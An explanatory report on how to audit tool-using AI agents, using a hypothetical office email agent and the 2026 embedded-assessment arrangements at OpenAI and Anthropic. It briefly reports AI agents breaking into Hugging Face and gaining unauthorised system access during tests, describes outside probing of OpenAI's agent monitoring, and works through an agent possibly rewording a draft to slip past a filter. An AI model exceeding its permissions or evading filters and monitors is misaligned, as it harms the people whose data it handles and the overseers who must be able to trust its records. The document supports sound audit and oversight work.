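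*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to an imagined AI company whose engineers use a coding agent internally, with no customers or real incident involved. The researchers, from Oxford, the risk organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, used published safety frameworks, system cards and laws to describe who controls what, then checked that description for missing pieces.

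They found four duties with no named holder:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the system
- reporting incidents

The published documents also describe mechanisms that enforce rules, such as a restricted environment for running code, but do not identify who writes the rules. They name someone who can widen the agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it.

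These are gaps in the public record, and a real company may have people in all these roles without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues make no claim about any particular company, and they accept that other analysts would draw the loops differently. But the gaps matter to an outside auditor, who cannot check whether someone has performed a duty without knowing whose duty it is. Some of these duties are also legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to verify that they are met.

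A small office can ask the same questions about who writes each rule, who enforces it, who learns that it has failed, and who can stop the agent. It may find that its supplier can add a new tool in an afternoon but that nobody has the authority to remove one.

### Putting the agent's authority in writing

Suppose an employee can open 5,000 customer records and an agent works under the employee's login. The agent can then open all 5,000 to answer one email, without breaking into anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a properly identified agent can still misuse valid authority if that authority is too broad or if context gets lost between steps.

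The auditor needs a written record of what the agent had permission to do before judging what it did. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or the office gave it too much. The remedies differ, because the office can fix excessive permissions without changing the model.

Much delegation in offices is implicit. An employee types "please deal with this complaint", and the software infers that the agent may read the file, contact the customer and perhaps offer a refund. Explicit delegation leaves a record that someone can check later. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this record a mandate, which includes the agent's goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The person who grants the mandate must be able to revoke it. The paper also warns that the agent may interpret the mandate differently from how this person meant it, which is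 a reason to name records, recipients and actions in it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) limits an agent to what the account holder could already do and has authorised it to do. The employee's own privileges are therefore the upper limit, but that limit is far too generous if the employee has access to 5,000 records, so the office should set a lower one for each task. It should also separate permission to draft from permission to send. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes this distinction for safety-critical software, where a system that drafts an update needs different authority from one that releases it to patients. The paper adds that authority should narrow as the evidence weakens. For example, the email agent might send routine replies itself but only draft a reply when it is unsure which customer has written.

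Authority also needs limits when the agent passes work on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that holds only under certain conditions or until a certain time, and can narrow with each handover. The office might let the agent give the outside service a postcode but not a name. A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), covers cryptographic methods that prevent anyone further down the chain from widening a permission. In some of these schemes, however, a model may choose the initial scope, and the cryptography doesn't guarantee that this scope suits the task. Other schemes keep a history of the session and reject forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing a stranger.

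### Rules for machines and standards for people

Software can check some criteria, while others require a person's judgement. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a concern into a checkable rule, using a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses details of the appointment in its email to colleagues.

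The researchers first identify the people the agent affects and what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for colleagues. They then identify losses, which are the ways the agent could damage those values, and the behaviour that could cause them. From these they derive requirements, one of which is that notifications contain only essential details and no private information unless the user explicitly allows it. A program cannot reliably decide what is "essential", so the researchers write a stricter specification. It treats every detail of an event, and anything derived from those details, as private from people who are not attending, and it prohibits emails that contain data private from the recipient.

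A separate program can then block a forbidden action, require a necessary one, allow a safe one or ask the user to confirm. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in a formal model, where a program searched all sequences of actions up to a fixed length and found no violations once the rules were in force. The guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly, so someone still has to judge what is private, but they can do so before the agent acts.

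Researchers who test agents seldom write rules this precise. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 49 gave the agent no safety rules and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had rules that someone could verify. One benchmark treated a question about whether a sales lead was qualified as a privacy violation in one task, but expected an answer to an almost identical question in another. No single rule fits both cases, so no office could use them as an audit criterion.

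Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of more precise rules, for customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%), mostly through simple checks such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The proportion was 86% for the customer service and car rules together but 60% for the medical rules, which the researchers had generated with language models. The overall figure is therefore a poor prediction for any particular office, but it suggests that code could enforce many rules now left to a model's discretion.

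The remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of a procedure and common sense. Changing such a rule can sometimes make it checkable. Under one customer service rule, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could instead block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The new rule is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. Keeping the original purpose beside the checkable version helps the auditor notice when the agent follows the rule but defeats its purpose.

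For standards that need judgement, the office should name the people who will apply them and give examples of emails that pass and fail. If two reviewers disagree about many of the same emails, the standard is probably too vague to support a verdict.

### How the criterion can decide the verdict

Precise criteria can still conflict. In the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica objected to unequal false positive rates, while the developer defended the scores as calibrated. The invented figures below show how they could both be right about the same tool.

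| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Marked high risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Marked low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Non-reoffenders marked high risk | 20 (33%) | 10 (14%) |

The tool is calibrated because a high-risk mark means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group, and a low-risk mark means 20%. But 40% of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B, and someone in group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to have been marked high risk as someone in group B who does not. With a two-level score like this one, making the false positive rates equal would make the marks mean different things in the two groups.

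Someone has to decide which error matters more, preferably before seeing the results. An office that chooses its privacy rule after reading the leaked email can choose one that the email satisfies. Vadlamani and colleagues think this problem is worse for safety than for fairness. Regulations include some numerical tests of fairness, such as the American four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which groups are selected. Many safety researchers, by contrast, assume that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

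### Who writes the criteria

The law sets some criteria regardless of what the office prefers, and the developer's terms of use may set others. The office will probably write the rest, although it benefits from criteria that are easy to meet. The people whose data is at stake usually have no part in choosing the criteria.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) had outsiders help map Avola, a system that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and is not a language model. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms. Eight people took part in the study, and six of them annotated a map of the system: two municipal staff, two from the ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

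Municipal staff expanded the map to include the politicians who approve the software. Civil society staff added other places to complain and asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the current version. The ombudsman's staff added organisations that help citizens, and one staff member observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

The researchers used these contributions to work out how the system might fail. In one scenario, out-of-date information leads to a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker accepts it. The citizen complains, but the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody looks for patterns across complaints, the developer may never learn of the fault. The scenario is hypothetical, though the city's internal assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to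 it". The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in that document.

No benefit claimants took part in the study by De Troya and colleagues, who reason that ombudsmen and civil society groups already act on claimants' behalf and have expertise that people often need when seeking redress. That is a good argument for including ombudsmen and these groups, but they may not know which mistakes hurt claimants most. The study is also small and covers one city.

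The office could show its draft criteria to several customers and a consumer organisation, and read old complaints for problems missing from the draft. Customers will disagree. One may want every letter copied to an accountant, while another may want nothing to leave the office. A named manager has to decide and record the objections they overrule, so that the auditor can see whose interests were set aside.

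### Where the map can stop

One objection to auditing a whole system is that it has no clear boundary. The outside service has suppliers, those suppliers use other software, and the employee who approves the emails may be tired because the office is short of staff. Any of these could affect an email. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary at the edge of the company and included only the functions they needed to reveal representative hazards.

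For the office, the auditor can start from the outgoing email and work backwards. A part belongs in the audit if a plausible change to it could turn a pass into a failure on at least one criterion. The auditor can stop looking inside that part once its inputs and outputs show whether it caused a failure and who would have to fix it. For the outside service, the auditor examines what the agent sends and what comes back, and has a reason to look further if the replies contain another customer's data.

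Companies could abuse such a rule by refusing access to an awkward part and calling it out of scope. Davis and colleagues mention an audit of the hiring company Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors could not access the others. Those auditors considered it just as important to define what they were not auditing as what they were. An auditor can safely leave out an irrelevant part, but should give no verdict on any criterion that depends on a relevant part they could not access.

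The rule also makes the map depend on the criteria. If a customer raises a harm that nobody had considered, the office may need a new criterion, which may bring another part into scope.

### A scope and criteria for the email agent

Suppose the audit covers every email the agent drafted or sent for the customer service team in March. Under its written mandate, the agent may read the record of the customer it is answering, send a postcode to the outside service, reply to known recipients, and draft but not send emails to new ones. The scope might look like this.

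| Part | Who controls it | What the audit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | The version in use and its behaviour inside the product, but not its training |
| Prompt, memory, filter and template | Integrator | Their contents and the order in which they act |
| Customer records and permissions | Office | Which records the agent could open, which it did open, and whether they were accurate |
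| Outside service | Supplier | What the agent sent and received; the supplier refuses access to its internal systems |
| Approval and suspension | Customer service manager | Who approved each email to a new recipient, and who can stop the agent |
| Complaints | Nobody yet | How complaints reach someone who can act; the office must name an owner before the audit begins |

Because the supplier's systems are closed, the auditor does not judge whether the supplier deletes customers' data. The office consults customers and then sets the following criteria.

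| Criterion | How the auditor checks it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens only the record of the customer it is answering | Software compares each record with the task | It opens any other record, even if nothing leaks |
| The agent gives the outside service only a postcode | Software checks each request | It sends any other personal data |
| Emails go only to the customer or to people the customer has named in writing | Software compares addresses with an approved list | An email goes to anyone else |
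| An employee approves each email to a new recipient | Software looks for an approval that predates sending | The approval is missing or late |
| An email contains only what the recipient needs | Two people review a sample separately, and the privacy officer settles disagreements | The reviewers or the privacy officer find an unnecessary personal detail |
| A named person can suspend the agent within an hour of a serious complaint | The auditor runs a timed drill | The agent is still able to send emails after an hour |

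Under these criteria, an email to a customer's accountant passes the recipient test only if the customer has named the accountant in writing. It can still fail on content if the agent includes a detail from the record that the accountant does not need.

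## Choosing the auditor and agreeing access

The office could ask its own privacy officer to audit the March emails. The privacy officer knows the system and could start tomorrow, but also settles disagreements about what an email may contain, so they would be judging some of their own decisions. An outside auditor would not have this conflict, but could examine only what the office, the integrator and the supplier agreed to make available. Choosing an auditor usually means giving up some access or some independence, though a good contract can reduce the loss.

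### What each kind of auditor can see

The table compares five possible auditors of the email agent.

| Auditor | What they can see | What they can conclude | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own staff | The office's logs, and the employees who approve emails | Whether the agent kept to the office's rules, though outsiders may doubt the answer | The managers whose work they judge |
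| A contracted outside firm | Whatever the contract opens to them | A verdict on the agreed scope | The client, for access and often for fees |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether someone broke the law, perhaps with a penalty | Legislators, for powers and budget |
| Outside researchers | Published documents, and the agent's replies to their own messages | Patterns in its behaviour, but seldom the cause | Funders, and the supplier's terms of use |
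| Users and recipients | Their own requests and emails | That something went wrong in one case | Whoever handles complaints |

Inside access does not guarantee that a company corrects a fault quickly. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the gap, but the company left it open for eleven months despite having full access to its own systems.

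Regulators can act without the company's consent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that 80 incidents had shown a "loss of control". One was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A court has yet to judge these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it is a poor way to check next month's emails because it usually begins after the harm and may take years.

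Users and researchers are most useful when they work with someone who has access. A recipient can point the auditor to a particular bad email, and a researcher who writes to the agent under a hundred invented names can show whether it was an isolated error, but neither can find out which record the agent opened. The sensible arrangement for the office is probably to have an outside firm give the verdict while the privacy officer collects the records and passes on complaints.

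### Five arrangements from 2026

What an outside firm can conclude depends on its contract. The contract has to settle which systems and data the firm may examine, who will do the work, whom they may interview, how much time and money they will have, and who controls the published report. AI developers and outside assessors agreed several such contracts in 2026. Most of this work concerns models in training, testing or internal use, with no customers involved, but an auditor of the email agent would need to settle the same terms.

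Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of the August report for METR and called their review relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR had also worked with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, an exercise the news outlet CNA described in October.

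The other arrangements involve embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with access to its internal systems or staff. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms.

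| Arrangement | What the assessors can examine | People and time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal version of the report, and nothing else | Three authors | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI received 61 pages; the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
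| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
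| Accenture at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | A team led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business | No standard yet for what evaluators report |

METR's November agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an audit, because nobody has to respond to a verdict at the end.

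### How access limits the verdict

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an assessor's conclusions depend on the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. The report relied on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key domains.

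An audit contract should let the auditor agree with a conclusion while criticizing the evidence for it. If METR had been limited to "agree" or "disagree", readers would have learned either that the risk was low or that the evidence was poor, but not both.

The August report received two reviews with very different access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but had to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

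The reviews covered different sections, so comparing them cannot show how much difference the access made. METR's wider study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research provides a better clue. Discussing the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. He thinks adding the unreleased models made that argument untenable. Even a skilled assessor could not have made this comparison without access to those models.

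Anthropic also writes the thresholds that METR assessed it against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but the auditor should record which version applies before looking at the results.

### Narrow scope and approved interviewees

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees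 can point out what assessors have missed.

Apollo's assessors may talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, although they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Requiring corroboration is reasonable, since employees can be wrong or hold a grudge. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee who isn't on it and wants to report a manager's shortcut would first have to let the company know they were talking to the assessors.

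Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing fails if auditors come in for one specific job. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

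OpenAI itself concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Yet OpenAI had recently described much the same check as a job for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in its September principles the company included the question of whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity.

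OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to interview people not on the list, and the company says it is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the projects as a first step.

AI companies also worry that evaluators could leak secrets to rivals. The concern is legitimate, and attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But security does not justify every restriction. During the summer pilot, the METR and Redwood researchers could read internal code while working under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The same precautions would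 presumably make it safe to show an assessor some Slack messages. A company may have other reasons to withhold certain messages, such as employees' privacy or legal advice, and could exclude only those.

The office will face a smaller version of this dispute. Its contract should let the auditor choose which employees to interview and speak to them without a manager present. Otherwise the auditor may hear only from people who read every draft before approving it.

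Time limits matter as much as permissions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), whereas Apollo has four months. An assessor who discovers in the last week that an important log is missing needs the right to extend the work. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

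### Redaction and publication

Nearly every developer wants to remove trade secrets and security details from a public report. Readers mainly need to know whether anything has been removed.

Under the October terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the minor changes they made after its feedback did not alter their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because readers normally see only the reviews a company allowed. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company redacted from their summary, though they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

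The November review had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This mattered in METR's wider study, where Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed the conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow AI research down. Readers know about the redactions and can lower their confidence accordingly, but they cannot check that part of the argument.

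Transluce has the same kind of right, with the unusual limit that its public report can cover only released models. It will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but those findings will be left out of the public report, and outsiders have no other way to examine such models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers about it.

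OpenAI's September principles also give developers time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security weakness, since an early report could help attackers. But the contract should set a deadline, or a developer could postpone the report indefinitely by delaying the repair.

Assessors need secrecy too, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass them. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) looks at cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. More simply, the office can let the auditor send test emails from ordinary-looking addresses without telling the integrator which ones they are.

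### Payment and other business

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Apart from this fee, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

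The larger concern is Accenture's other business with Anthropic, because a damaging report on Anthropic's Claude models could hurt Accenture's own sales. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, the two companies agreed in 2025 to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude, and Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture had predicted that its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in a year.

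On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should, at minimum, have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Anthropic could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee, but Accenture would appear to fail these conditions because of its other business with such companies. Anthropic has responded in part by keeping the deal non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, which would help if they examine the same questions and can publish disagreements.

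An auditor that refuses payment from the company it audits removes one source of pressure. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Unpaid auditors still depend on the company for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and a harsh first report could put that assessment at risk.

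An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some evidence that such incentives matter (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model.

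### Legal duties, voluntary promises and a standards board

Some laws already set these terms for other kinds of system. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor cannot accept fees that depend on the result, or sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. A similar rule might exclude Accenture, depending on whether its Claude business counted as related.

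Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. Registration would help the agency identify auditors, but not necessarily judge their competence. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers have a defence against some lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

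OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by choosing a friendly auditor or dismissing a critical one.

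*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an oversight board for AI audits. The United States created such a board for financial auditing after the Enron scandal. It registers the auditors of public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can discipline them. A similar board for AI could set a minimum level of access and a common rule on redactions, so that assessors would not each have to negotiate alone with the companies they assess. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that standards are missing, so they would find it hard to object in principle.

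Some pieces of a standard already exist. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and the *Frontier AI Auditing* framework defines four levels of assurance. A common scale would be useful because "embedded" now covers both a six-week pilot with selected files and access comparable to an employee's. However, the largest developers and their preferred auditors could dominate the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. A board would need members who represent the people AI systems affect.

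### Whether audits have consequences

Older evidence is discouraging. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultants and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but when Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers had so much discretion over whether the law applied to them that outsiders could not tell whether a missing report was a violation.

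Later evidence from the city points to weak enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The 2026 reviews have led to some practical changes. After criticising the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

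Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed those transcripts only while assembling material for METR's review.

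All these improvements came from companies that chose to cooperate, and the assessors had no power to compel them. It is also unclear what will follow from METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. The office can do better by agreeing in its own contract to answer every finding in writing within a month, pay the auditor to test each repair, and send the full report to a director with the authority to suspend the agent.

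## Keeping records from which actions can be reconstructed

An auditor with access to every log in the office might still be unable to explain the leaked email, because the logs may lack the one detail that matters. Nian and colleagues set out what records an agent system has to leave before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding under a stated rule (either "comply" or "violate"), r is the chain of people and components behind the action, and σ is whatever protects the record from tampering. The system must meet one condition for each item.

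| Item | Condition | What the auditor could establish in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action recoverability: the log contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them | Which customer's record the agent opened |
| Context (c) | Lifecycle coverage: the log shows the phases of the task, including retries and approvals | Whether a filter had blocked an earlier version of the email |
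| Finding (ν) | Policy checkability: the log has every field that the rule depends on | Whether an employee approved the email before it went out |
| Chain (r) | Responsibility attribution: the log links each action to whoever set it off | Which agent queried the outside service, and for which employee |
| Protection (σ) | Evidence integrity: people can detect changes to the log | Whether anyone edited the log after the complaint |

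Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions, because a verdict with any item missing is incomplete or untrustworthy. They also think the five are enough, because other candidates either fall under one of them or, like privacy, limit how people may collect the evidence. They offer no formal proof of this, and the argument depends on accepting their form of verdict. Even a full verdict leaves open who should answer for the harm, since the chain shows only who and what took part.

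### The email agent's log

Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a customer's refund details to the customer's accountant. The office has never written to the accountant, but the customer has named the accountant in writing. The log below is invented. All ten actions are relevant to the office's rules, and a full entry has four fields: the time, who or what acted, the input and the output.

| Action | Phase | Fields in the log | What is missing |
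|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee gives the agent the task | Request | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| 2. The agent opens a customer record | Gathering | 3 of 4 | Which customer's record |
| 3. A connector queries the outside service for the agent | Gathering | 2 of 4 | What it sent and what came back |
| 4. The agent reads its memory | Gathering | 3 of 4 | Which note it retrieved |
| 5. The agent writes a draft | Drafting | 3 of 4 | The text, which the next draft overwrote |
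| 6. The agent tries to send the draft | Blocked attempt | No entry | Everything |
| 7. The filter blocks the draft | Blocked attempt | No entry | Everything |
| 8. The agent writes a new draft | Redrafting | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| 9. The employee approves an email | Approval | 2 of 4 | Who approved it (the team shares a login) and which email it was |
| 10. The agent sends the email | Sending | 4 of 4 | Nothing |

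Nian and colleagues define measures for each condition. The main ones give the following results.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the necessary fields, among actions with an entry | 25 ÷ 32 = 78% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% |
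| Gap burden | Amount of activity in the phases that are not visible | 2 actions |
| Policy decidability rate | Rules that the log can settle ÷ all checkable rules | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a full chain ÷ all relevant actions | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

The four rules are the office's criteria that software can check on a single email. They cover which records the agent opens, what it gives the outside service, who receives the email and whether an employee approved it. The log shows that the recipient rule was followed, because the last entry contains the accountant's address, which is on the customer's list. It doesn't show whether the other three were followed. For instance, the approval entry could refer to any of the emails the team dealt with that morning.

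Four actions cannot be attributed. Two have no entry, one is an approval with no name attached, and one was made through a connector that serves several agents without recording which one called it.

The first three percentages look good, but the auditor can't tell whether the agent opened the wrong record, or whether the leaked detail came from the outside service or from memory. An average weights every field equally, even though a missing customer number can ruin an audit and a missing time may not matter.

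The blocked attempt shows how much a small gap in the records can matter. Suppose the filter stopped the first draft because it contained an account number, and the email that went out gives the number in words. The agent may simply write numbers that way, or it may have changed the wording to get past the filter. An auditor would need the two missing entries to tell these very different findings apart.

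The coverage figures are also hard to calculate in practice, because getting 8 ÷ 10 requires knowing that there were ten actions when the log has entries for only eight. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with phases, since their measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help. The measures are therefore easiest to use in a rehearsal, where testers know everything the agent did. If the office wanted to judge auditability by thresholds, it would also have to decide how high each figure must be, and the paper gives no guidance on that.

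### Why one missing field can prevent a verdict

To check the approval rule, an auditor has to know which email each approval refers to. If the log's format has no field for this, nobody can match an approval to an email. Logging more events wouldn't help, because the new entries would lack the field too.

Nian and colleagues prove the general result in a few lines. A rule can be decided only if the log entries that bear on it together supply every field it needs. If a necessary field is missing from each of those entries, it is also missing from their combined content, so the rule is undecidable. This holds for any number of entries and for every rule that needs the missing field.

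*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a related result. In one version of the morning, the employee approved the email to the accountant. In another, the employee approved a different email and the agent sent this one without permission. Both versions leave the same log, so any method that reads only the log must give both the same verdict. "Comply" would be wrong in the second version, and "violate" would be wrong in the first. An auditor who has only the log and wants to avoid error must answer "undecidable".

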